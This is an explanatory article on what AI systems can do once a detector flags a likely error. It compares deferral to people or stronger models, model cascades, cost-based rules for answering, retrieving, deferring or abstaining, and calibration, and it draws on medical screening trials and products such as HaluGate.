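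## Does handing flagged cases to a person or a stronger model reduce errors?

A search can confirm that a court decision exists, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the argument. The system can defer such cases to a person or a stronger model. This reduces errors only if whoever receives the case does better on it than the first model did. Often they don't, because questions that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people and larger models too.

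### Sending people the cases they are worst at

The simplest rule defers every case whose detector score passes the threshold, regardless of who will receive the case. In an invented example, the legal assistant gets 100 questions about citations and 100 about foreign law, and the law librarian has time to answer 100 of the 200.

| | Model is right | Librarian is right |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 80% | 98% |
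| Foreign law | 60% | 45% |

The model is less sure about foreign law, so the simple rule sends those questions to the librarian, who gets 45 right. With the model's 80 correct answers on citations, that makes 125, compared with 140 without any deferral. Sending the librarian the citations instead gives 158 correct answers, 98 from the librarian and 60 from the model, even though the model is more confident about citations.

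*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a melanoma detection model that is inaccurate on tumours without pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these tumours, the model should make the prediction itself despite its uncertainty.

Ordinary rejection learning adds a fixed penalty to the training loss for every case the model hands to a decision-maker. Learning to defer, an alternative, replaces that penalty with the loss from the decision-maker's answer, so the penalty is small where the decision-maker is reliable and large where they aren't. The two methods are equivalent if the decision-maker does equally well on every case.

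Madras and colleagues tested deferral on records of criminal defendants and patients, with programs simulating the decision-makers. In one experiment, the decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but the researchers reversed 30% of the decision-maker's predictions for one group (younger defendants in one dataset, men in the other), which made it less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to defer more cases from the group where the decision-maker was reliable and fewer from the other, and its best versions were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone. A reviewer can therefore be useful even if the model is better on average. Real people's mistakes are probably less regular than these simulated ones, and so harder to learn.

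### How a system learns when to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule for the case where all errors are equally costly and the expert's time is free. The system should defer when

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

where x is everything the model knows about the case. A model that is 95% sure should still defer to an expert who is right 99% of the time, and a model that is only 40% sure should answer if the expert would be right 30% of the time.

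One way to apply the rule is to estimate the two probabilities separately and compare them. This works for a finished model, but it doesn't train the model for the cases it will keep. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of a model that can only separate two classes with a straight line, and an expert who perfectly classifies the larger of two groups of cases. If the model learns from both groups, its line will probably fit neither. If training takes the expert into account, the line can fit the smaller group, and the system can defer to the expert on the larger one.

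To train both parts together, they treat "defer" as one more label that the model can choose. For a case whose correct label is y, the loss is

L = −log p(y) − m × log p(defer)

where m is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, training raises only the probability of the correct label. When the expert was right, it also raises the probability of deferring.

If the expert is right with probability q, then with enough data and a flexible enough model, the output for each label approaches its true probability divided by 1 + q, and the output for "defer" approaches q / (1 + q). If the best label has a probability of 60% and the expert is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.33 for that label and 0.44 for "defer", so the system defers. If the expert is right only 50% of the time, they are 0.40 and 0.33, so the model answers.

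The method needs a record of the expert's answers to cases whose true answers are known. It also assumes a fixed list of labels, which open-ended text doesn't have. The operator of a language model could more easily leave the model unchanged and compare its accuracy with the reviewers' accuracy for each topic and range of detector scores.

The detector's score is still useful in a system that has learned to defer. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added the model's uncertainty to such a system. For detecting fluid around the lungs, this cut the share of patients passed to experts from 69% to 36%, while the F1 score stayed at 0.96.

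### The load on reviewers

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. A detector with t = 0.72 and f = 0.10 flags 360 of the 500 wrong answers and 950 of the 9,500 correct ones. Reviewers receive 1,310 cases, of which 27% are wrong (the flag precision), and never see the other 140 errors. At five minutes per case, the reviews take about 109 hours, or about 18 minutes for each wrong answer flagged.

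Reviewers also make mistakes. As with retrieval, let r be the chance that a flagged wrong answer is still wrong after review, and b the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct one. The number of errors left is then

140 + 360r + 950b

| Reviewer | Errors left in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|
| No review | 500 |
| Never makes a mistake | 140 |
| Leaves 25% of wrong answers wrong, spoils 3% of correct ones | 259 |
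| Leaves 50% wrong, spoils 10% | 415 |
| Leaves 50% wrong, spoils 20% | 510 |

The reviewer in the last row corrects 180 errors but introduces slightly more by spoiling correct answers. When errors are rarer, fewer spoiled answers cancel the benefit. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong answers makes things worse overall by spoiling 4% of the correct ones.

Many teams won't have 109 hours for review. If reviewers have time for only 500 cases and pick them at random from the 1,310 flagged, they will see about 137 errors. If the operator instead raises the threshold until the detector flags only 500 answers, reviewers will see about 230 errors, assuming the normal model of scores and an AUROC of 0.90. Reviewers with limited time should start with the highest scores, unless some errors would do much more harm than others.

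The operator also has to decide what to do with a flagged answer that nobody reviews in time. Withholding it makes the user wait or go without an answer. If the system sends it out unchecked, the error rate rises when reviewers are busy.

### A trial in breast cancer screening

Some of the best field evidence on using a score to direct people's attention comes from breast cancer screening, where the score estimates the risk of cancer in a whole X-ray examination. It doesn't flag individual tokens or estimate whether a piece of AI output is wrong. These studies can therefore show whether score-guided review works when the score is good, but not whether text detectors are good enough to guide review.

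*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, as is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

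*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group had a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% reduction in workload given in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-guided reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
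| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. The difference in the last row, 82 cancers against 93, could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-guided reading was at most 20% worse on that measure, and AI-guided reading met that limit.

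The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from sending high-risk cases to a second reader, because the AI system also marked suspicious areas in the images. Since most examinations had fewer readers than usual, the marks probably account for much of the increase in detected cancers. A radiologist also read every examination, whatever its score, so the trial doesn't support releasing low-scoring cases without a human check, which is what a text system does when it sends out unflagged answers.

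In the control group, two radiologists together missed about a quarter of the cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which double reading found about 70% of cancers. Checking a citation is a very different task, but these figures suggest that it is too optimistic to assume reviewers catch every error they see.

### CoDoC, an earlier study on past cases

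In the Swedish trial, a person always made the final decision. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, presented CoDoC, a system that either accepts the AI's reading of an image without involving a clinician or sends the image through the usual clinical process.

CoDoC is a practical form of learning to defer because it does not require retraining the AI model. For each case in a training sample, it needs only the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate how reliable the AI and the clinicians are at each score, then defers to the clinicians in the score ranges where they do better. The sample contains few cancers, so many cut-offs would look equally good on it, and CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores before choosing the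 cut-offs.

The researchers tested it on past mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. The clinical process used two readers, with a third opinion if needed.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Clinical process alone | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

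The version in the last row did better than the AI and the clinicians on both measures, and it cut the clinicians' workload by about two thirds. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 21%.

These results come from opinions that clinicians had already given during routine screening. If a hospital used CoDoC, its clinicians would see only the cases that the system passed on, which might change how they read those cases. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, describes the medical settings in the study as hypothetical.

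CoDoC didn't help with every AI system. In tests with five commercial products that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of them. For the other two, the researchers found that no deferral rule based on the products' scores could have significantly improved results. Deferral helps only if the person is better on some identifiable group of cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that, on liver scans, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early fibrosis. Its combined system needed 74–92% fewer assessments by radiologists.

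### Ignored alerts and trust in unflagged cases

Reviewers who see many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. They may also check unflagged cases less carefully because the software seems to have cleared them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides some data on both problems. The study followed 461,818 women in the German screening programme, where 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use AI software.

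The software tagged examinations it rated as clearly normal. It also raised an alert when a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert appeared only after the radiologist's own judgement, so it couldn't influence the first reading.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and rejected 1,156, just over half. The 1,077 they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. These alerts clearly helped, because in each of those 204 cases the radiologist had initially seen nothing suspicious. Many of the alerts were false alarms that the radiologists may have been right to reject, so the high rejection rate alone doesn't demonstrate alert fatigue. Only later follow-up of the women could show how many cancers the radiologists dismissed.

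Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert, though the tagged ones may just have been easier to read. The published counts allow a rough check for over-trust, because the software also rated the control group's examinations without showing radiologists the results.

| Examinations that the software rated normal | Tag shown to at least one radiologist | Tag hidden |
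|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Share sent to a group of radiologists for discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists found cancer less often in these examinations when the tag was visible, but this is weak evidence that they trusted it too much. They sent the same share of examinations for discussion in both groups, the difference is based on only 45 cancers, and the radiologists chose when to use the software.

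In this study, relying too heavily on the AI's normal tags would have done little harm. Of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, only 20 were in examinations tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists with AI found 17.6% more cancers than those without it, and that the increase would still have been 16.7% if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Relying on a text detector that misses 28% of errors is much less safe.

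Both problems could get worse when errors are rare, because a reviewer who has approved a hundred answers in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next. Cancer was rare in the German study, where radiologists found it in about 6 of every 1,000 women. But neither the German nor the Swedish study varied how common cancer was, so they can't separate the effect of rarity from the difficulty of the images. An operator can test its reviewers by adding a few answers with known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch. These added errors have to stay rare, or the reviewers may become more alert than usual.

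### People checking highlighted text

A system can also show readers where an answer is uncertain and leave the checking to them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person judged GPT-4o-mini's answers to eight difficult medical questions, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. Four answers were right and four were wrong.

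The researchers compared a plain answer with three other displays. One gave an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another gave a score for each step of the argument, and the third shaded each word in red according to how improbable it was.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
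| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (88.6%, against 82.7% for the plain answer) and when it was wrong (57.3% against 51.7%). Readers may have taken the unshaded words as confirmed, though the experiment didn't test this.

Scores for each step didn't increase agreement, but participants checked less. They clicked on a link for 32% of the questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for the plain answer. One participant who saw these scores explained that the AI had already summarised the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge the answer's reliability instead of looking elsewhere.

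The study shows why we shouldn't assume that highlights help, but it didn't test a good detector. The shading came from raw token probabilities, which are a poor guide to errors in long answers, and the other scores were the model's own stated confidence. Highlights from a probe trained on labelled errors might work better. The participants also weren't professional reviewers, and half of the answers they saw were wrong, so the results may not apply to trained staff who see few errors.

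Even good highlights leave some errors unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026) gives a short passage a higher score when the model repeats its claim less consistently across several sampled answers. People checked 2,000 such passages written by Qwen3-14B. Of the 291 that scored at least 0.5, 77.7% were wrong. But 8.6% of the other passages were wrong too, because the model had made the same mistake in every sample. If only the 291 were highlighted, someone who checked only the highlights could find at most about 226 of the 373 errors, or 61%.

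Experts don't always diagnose more accurately when a model gives them a second opinion. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes a test in which medical experts diagnosed 200 cases with help from a language model trained to recognise uncertainty. The model disagreed with 28 of the experts' 38 wrong initial diagnoses and 14 of their 162 correct ones, so using disagreement to flag expert errors would have had a true positive rate of 74% and a false positive rate of 9%. Yet the model's help didn't substantially improve the experts' diagnostic accuracy, although they got better at recognising and explaining uncertainty. A flag can alert an expert to an error without supplying the right diagnosis, and in this test the experts were more accurate than the model.

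### Passing hard steps to a stronger model

A stronger model can take more cases than a person and answer within seconds. In a cascade, a small, cheap model handles every question first, and the system passes the uncertain ones to a larger model. If the small model costs c₁ per question, the large one costs c₂, and the system passes on a share s, the average cost is

c₁ + s × c₂

If the small model costs a tenth as much per question as the large one and the system sends 22% of questions on to the large one, the cascade costs 0.1 + 0.22 = 0.32 times as much as using the large model for every question.

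*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. A wrong action can be hard to undo, so it may help to bring in the larger, stronger model for a single step instead of the whole task. At each step, the small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If the average negative log-probability of the action's tokens exceeds a threshold, the large model does its own reasoning and chooses the action instead, with no further check on its choice.

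The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice tasks, aiming for about five calls to the large model per task. They then ran 400 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. An agent failed if it hadn't finished within 50 steps.

| System | Tasks completed | Cost of 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
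| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | about $45 |

The cascade completed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.2 alone, though the difference is within the range of chance, and it cost a little over a third as much. It made 1,447 calls to GPT-5.2, compared with 9,898 when GPT-5.2 chose every action.

However, the error flag accounts for only part of this success. Calling GPT-5.2 at random steps raised the success rate by 8.7 points, and calling it at uncertain steps instead added another 3.8. That additional gain is uncertain because the standard deviation of the random system's result was 2.6 points. The score used as the trigger had an AUROC of only 0.68 for detecting bad steps. The flag probably does help, though, since using it beat random calls in every combination of models and environments that Piatrashyn and colleagues tested.

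The results on MiniGrid, in which an agent has to find a key and unlock a door, are more mixed. Qwen3-80B completed 85.5% of the tasks alone, 93.0% when it called GPT-5.2 at random and 95.0% when it called GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps. Calling at uncertain steps also took fewer calls than calling at random, 697 compared with 892. But GPT-5.2 alone completed 99.0% of the tasks, so Qwen3-80B still failed five times as often even when it called GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps.

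Calls to the large model also tended to come late. In ALFWorld, most came towards the end of a task, because the small model grew more uncertain after its earlier mistakes had caused problems. By then the large model had to read a long history, which made each call more expensive, and it had fewer steps left to recover.

How much a cascade saves also depends on the small model's price. Running Llama-3.3-70B alone cost $29.24, and calling GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps raised that only to $30.76. However, this was only about a third less than the cost of using GPT-5.2 alone.

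### Errors that both models make

A stronger model's overall accuracy can be a poor predictor of its accuracy on flagged cases. Suppose a small model gets 20% of 1,000 questions wrong, a large one gets 10% wrong, and the detector again flags 72% of wrong answers (t = 0.72) and 10% of correct ones (f = 0.10). The system sends the large model 144 questions the small model got wrong and 80 it got right, and leaves 56 errors unflagged.

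If the two models' errors were independent, the large model would get 10% of the flagged questions wrong, whether or not the small model had answered them correctly. More realistically, obscure names and badly worded questions cause errors in both models. The large model might then get 40% of the questions that the small model got wrong incorrect, but only 2.5% of those that the small model got right. If the small model gets 20% of all questions wrong, the large model's overall error rate would still be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%.

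| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged errors | 56 | 56 |
| Flagged errors that the large model also gets wrong | 14 | 58 |
| Correct answers that the large model spoils | 8 | 2 |
| Error rate of the cascade | 7.8% | 11.6% |
| Error rate of the large model alone | 10% | 10% |

The cascade is more accurate than the large model alone when the two models' errors are independent, but less accurate when they share errors. In the shared case, the large model fails to correct two fifths of the errors sent to it. Comparing the two answers doesn't solve the problem, because the models will agree on any misconception they have both learned. An operator can measure how much the models' errors overlap by labelling a sample of flagged answers and running the large model on the same questions.

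People can make the same errors as a model too, especially if they see its draft before forming their own view. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* warns that showing radiologists an AI's result can bias their judgement. The alerts in the German screening study avoided this by appearing only after the radiologist had decided. A law librarian could look up the relevant decisions before reading the assistant's draft, but each review would take longer.

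## How should a system choose among answering, retrieving, deferring and abstaining?

Every response to a flag has a drawback, whether that is an extra search, a reviewer's time or a user who leaves without an answer. If the operator can express these drawbacks and the harm of a wrong answer as losses on one scale, the system can choose the response with the lowest expected loss for each question.

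### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs C, abstaining costs A, a correct answer costs nothing, and p is the probability that the answer is wrong. Answering then costs Cp on average, so the system should answer when

Cp < A, or p < A / C

Under Chow's rule, a system answers when the expected penalty for answering is lower than the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 3 for abstaining, the system should answer whenever the probability of error is below 30%. The same rule gives a cut-off of 25% on a test that awards 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts 3 for a mistake and gives 0 for abstaining.

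The harm done by a wrong answer or a refusal depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. The two harms can also be hard to compare, for example when errors hurt patients and refusals take up doctors' time. Franc and colleagues prove that an operator who sets a target error rate or a minimum coverage, instead of weighing the two harms, ends up with the same kind of rule, a cut-off on the expected loss. Any cut-off therefore implies how bad a refusal is relative to a mistake. For example, an operator who refuses above a 20% probability of error treats a refusal as one fifth as bad as a mistake.

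### Four actions

Retrieval and deferral add two more expected costs to compare. Let a search cost s, leave a share r of wrong answers wrong and spoil a share b of correct ones. Let a review cost v, and let the reviewer err with probability h. The expected costs are:

Answer: Cp

Retrieve: s + C[rp + b(1 − p)]

Defer: v + Ch

Abstain: A

With the invented values C = 10, A = 3, s = 0.2, v = 2, r = 40%, b = 5% and h = 5%, the expected loss is 0.7 + 3.5p for retrieval and 2.5 for deferral.

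| Probability of error | Answer | Retrieve | Defer | Abstain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3 | answer |
| 30% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3 | retrieve |
| 60% | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 | defer |
| 80% | 8.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | defer |

The system should switch from answering to retrieving where 10p = 0.7 + 3.5p, which gives p ≈ 0.11. It should switch from retrieving to deferring where 0.7 + 3.5p = 2.5, or p ≈ 0.51. Abstaining always has a higher expected loss than deferring here, so the system never abstains. With no reviewer, it should retrieve between p ≈ 0.11 and p ≈ 0.66 and abstain above that.

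The system answers directly less often when it can search. If it could only answer or abstain, it would answer when the probability of error was 30% or lower, but a search that uses few resources is worth running once that probability reaches 11%.

### How the bands move

In the next table, one or two numbers change at a time. The poor search uses the rough estimates of r and b from the tests of GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude with a simple search engine. The weaker reviewer is one of the hypothetical reviewers from the discussion of deferral.

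| | Answer | Retrieve | Defer | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | below 11% | 11–51% | above 51% | never |
| No reviewer | below 11% | 11–66% | not available | above 66% |
| A wrong answer costs 100 | below 3% | never | never | above 3% |
| A wrong answer costs 100 and abstaining costs 30 | below 7% | never | above 7% | never |
| Poor search (r = 80%, b = 14%) | below 25% | never | above 25% | never |
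| Reviewer leaves 25% of wrong answers wrong and spoils 3% of correct ones | below 11% | 11–66% | never | above 66% |

When the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times larger, the system no longer uses search or review. Search turns one correct answer in 20 into a wrong one, which now adds an average penalty of 5, more than the penalty of 3 for abstaining. The reviewer's 5% error rate also adds an average penalty of 5. Review would be worthwhile only if the reviewer were wrong less than 1% of the time.

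That result holds only if the penalty for abstaining stays low. In medicine or law, someone who gets no answer may also come to harm. If the penalty for abstaining is also ten times higher, the system should pass every case with more than a 7% probability of error to the reviewer.

The last two rows show how much the choice depends on r, b and h, which operators rarely measure. The system should never retrieve with the poor search or defer to the weaker reviewer.

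### Deciding again after a search

The formulas assume that the system delivers whatever answer it produces after retrieval, but it could check that answer and choose again. If the probability of error is 50%, retrieval lowers it to 22.5% on average, and the total expected cost is 2.45.

Now suppose a second detector compares the new answers with the documents. It finds clear support for 70% of them, of which 2% are wrong. The other 30% are wrong about 70% of the time. The system delivers the first group and defers the second, at an expected cost of

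0.2 + 0.7 × 10 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.09

This is less than half the cost of delivering every new answer. Searching is also worthwhile again when a wrong answer costs 100 and abstaining costs 3. Delivering the supported answers and abstaining on the rest costs 0.2 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.5, compared with 3 for abstaining without searching. The calculation leaves out the cost of the second detector, which is small for a probe.

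### Why a good ranking is not enough

The rule compares p with fixed numbers such as 0.11 and 0.51, so p must be a calibrated probability, which a high AUROC does not guarantee. In this invented example, a model assigns a probability of error to each of 500 answers, and people then check the answers in five groups of 100.

| Stated probability of error | Wrong answers out of 100 | Recalibrated probability | Action on the stated number | Action on the recalibrated number |
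|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 4% | answer | answer |
| 2% | 10 | 9% | answer | answer |
| 4% | 8 | 9% | answer | answer |
| 6% | 40 | 40% | answer | retrieve |
| 9% | 70 | 70% | answer | defer |

The stated numbers rank the groups almost perfectly, but they are all below 11%, so the system answers every question, with an average loss of 2.64. Recalibrating the numbers reduces the average loss to 1.36.

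The third column uses isotonic regression, a common way to recalibrate. It replaces each score with the error rate observed among labelled answers with similar scores, but never lets the estimated rate fall as the score rises. The 2% group had 10 errors and the 4% group had only 8, so the method merges them and assigns 9% to both. Recalibration creates ties like this one but otherwise keeps the answers in the same order, so it hardly changes the AUROC.

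*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) applied this method to the confidence Qwen3-8B stated on PopQA questions. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.618 to 0.029.

If the penalty for each outcome never changes, an operator can skip the probabilities and pick the cut-offs that give the lowest average penalty on a labelled sample. Calibrated probabilities are more useful when penalties vary between questions, because they let the operator move the cut-offs without collecting new labels.

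### Applying the rule outside the model

Models choose poorly under the simpler approach of telling them the penalties and letting them decide. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. A correct answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned none. The models kept answering almost everything, although at a penalty of 100 a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

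The researchers then applied the optimal rule outside the models, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. But every score stayed below zero, so a system that never answered would have done better than any of them.

Poor calibration helps explain this. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy, averaged over all levels of abstention, was 0.53, against 0.18 for GPT-5 nano. Yet with the outside rule, Gemini's normalised score was lower, at −0.169 against −0.004. Gemini's average stated confidence was 89%, so many of its wrong answers probably passed the cut-off. GPT-5 nano's was 51%, so it presumably answered very little.

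Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared two ways of applying a confidence threshold to twelve versions of small open models. In the first, the prompt gave the minimum confidence for answering and told the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain". In the second, Moon made the model answer, asked it whether the answer was correct, recalibrated the probability it gave to "correct", and used software to compare that probability with the threshold.

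| Minimum confidence | Model decides: questions answered | Accuracy | Software decides: questions answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The models abstained on more than 90% of questions at every threshold, so the threshold in the prompt had little effect on how often they abstained. The software followed the threshold and scored clearly better at 50%. At 75% the two methods scored about the same, and at 90% neither scored much better than abstaining on every question.

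The labels for recalibration came from the same set of questions, which favours the software. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the software answered 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than a system that never answers. For one 7B model, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat never answering at the 75% threshold, but 200 were enough.

These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did abstain more as the threshold rose. But Moon points out that at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below a system that never answers.

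Models may do better if they are given the probabilities and can reason before answering. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize, and checking a box reduces the prize's value. The model followed the best strategy in 23% of cases without the probabilities and in 94% with them. With its reasoning mode switched off, the figure was only 20%, even with the probabilities.

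The benefit was much smaller on real questions, where the model had to choose between answering from memory and searching. Searching reduced the reward for a correct answer to between 10% and 65% of its full value.

| Method | Questions searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searching | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Searching every time | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
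| Model decides, given recalibrated confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Most of the gain came from letting the model choose, and the recalibrated confidence added only 0.010. Once a system has a calibrated probability, a few lines of code can compare the expected loss of each option exactly, so there is little reason to leave the comparison to the model.

### The kind of error

Two questions with the same probability of error can need different responses. A search can supply a fact the model lacks, such as the year of a court decision, but it may not help if the question is ambiguous.

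Suppose two decisions are called *Smith v. Jones*, and a user asks when the court decided the case. The model estimates a 60% chance that the user means the newer one. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10, answering for the newer case has an expected penalty of 10 × 0.4 = 4. A search would find both decisions but would not show which one the user means. Asking the user might carry a penalty of 0.5 and identify the right case.

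*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) traces the idea of making this choice by comparing expected losses to work by Paek and Horvitz in 2000. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) adds that uncertainty should matter most when mistakes carry a high loss. If the loss from a wrong date were only 1, the expected loss would be 0.4 for answering and 0.5 for asking the question, so the system should answer.

A clarifying question is also useless if the reply wouldn't change the answer. If the courts decided both cases in 2019, the system can say so without asking which one the user means. For this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends asking the question whose reply would most reduce the uncertainty that affects the decision, even if another detail is more uncertain.

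Contested judgements call for deferral to an expert. If a user asks whether an airline's conduct was reckless, a search may return legal decisions that point both ways, and the user can't settle the matter by clarifying the question. A lawyer has to weigh the decisions and take responsibility for the advice. The cost formula works poorly in such cases because experts may disagree about what counts as a wrong answer.

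A single error score doesn't show why an answer may be wrong, so the system needs another signal. This could be a classifier that recognises ambiguous questions, or a check of whether the documents contradict the answer or don't cover it.

### HaluGate

HaluGate is one of the better documented pipelines that make such a distinction. It comes from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, whose December 2025 post *Token-Level Truth* describes how it works.

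HaluGate first uses a classifier to determine whether the user's prompt calls for facts. Requests for poems, opinions and programming help skip the check. For factual prompts, HaluGate looks for results from tools the model has called, such as a database lookup. If there are none, it labels the response as unverified. If there are some, a second model compares the answer with them and scores every token.

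In vLLM's example, a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built from 1887 to 1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the model answers that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate flags "1950" and "500 meters". A third model then compares each flagged passage with the tool's results. It marks a contradiction as severe and a claim the results don't cover as less severe, and it drops the flag if the results support the passage.

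The default thresholds are 0.6 for the prompt classifier, 0.8 for tokens and 0.9 for the third model. The operator can choose among four actions, and can set different ones for different kinds of request:

| Setting | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|
| header | the answer goes out with a warning in its metadata |
| body | the system adds a warning to the text |
| block | the user gets an error message instead of the answer |
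| none | the system only logs the flag |

HaluGate doesn't search for better evidence or query another model, but other software can read its metadata and send flagged answers to a person. The full check adds 76 milliseconds at the median and 162 at the 99th percentile.

The token detector alone has an F1 score of 59%. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false. The third model can remove false flags but can't recover missed errors, so even if it worked perfectly, the F1 score would rise only to about 69%. The post gives no measured accuracy for the whole pipeline. It also reports a 72.2% efficiency gain from the prompt classifier when about 35% of prompts are not factual, which is hard to explain because skipping 35% of the checks should save at most about 35% of the work.

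The prompt classifier reached 96.4% accuracy in validation, but the project's documentation page *fact check routing* gives an accuracy of 80–90%. It also reports that 5–10% of factual prompts are misclassified as creative, and those prompts would skip the check entirely.

### Other products

Several large companies offer similar checks, mostly for answers based on supplied documents. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a guardrail that compares a model's claims with the customer's own files. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* covers NeMo Guardrails. Amazon's check needs a reference source and the user's question, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. Microsoft's correction feature in Azure rewrites unsupported text to match the source, for example changing "SuperWidget v2.1" to "v2.2".

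| Product | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guardrail | start at 0.7, raise it to avoid borderline flags | triggers an alert that the customer's software can act on |
| NeMo Guardrails, fact check | refuses below 0.5 | refuses to respond |
| NeMo Guardrails, consistency check | yes or no | replies "I don't know the answer to that" or adds a warning |
| Amazon Bedrock | set by the customer | blocks the answer or only reports the result |

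Adjusting a threshold may not change a system's decisions. In NeMo's self-check, a language model answers yes or no to whether the evidence supports the response, and the software converts that answer into a score between 0 and 1. NVIDIA says it uses a number only for consistency with its other methods. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 presumably changes nothing, because a yes-or-no answer contains no finer estimate of the probability of error.

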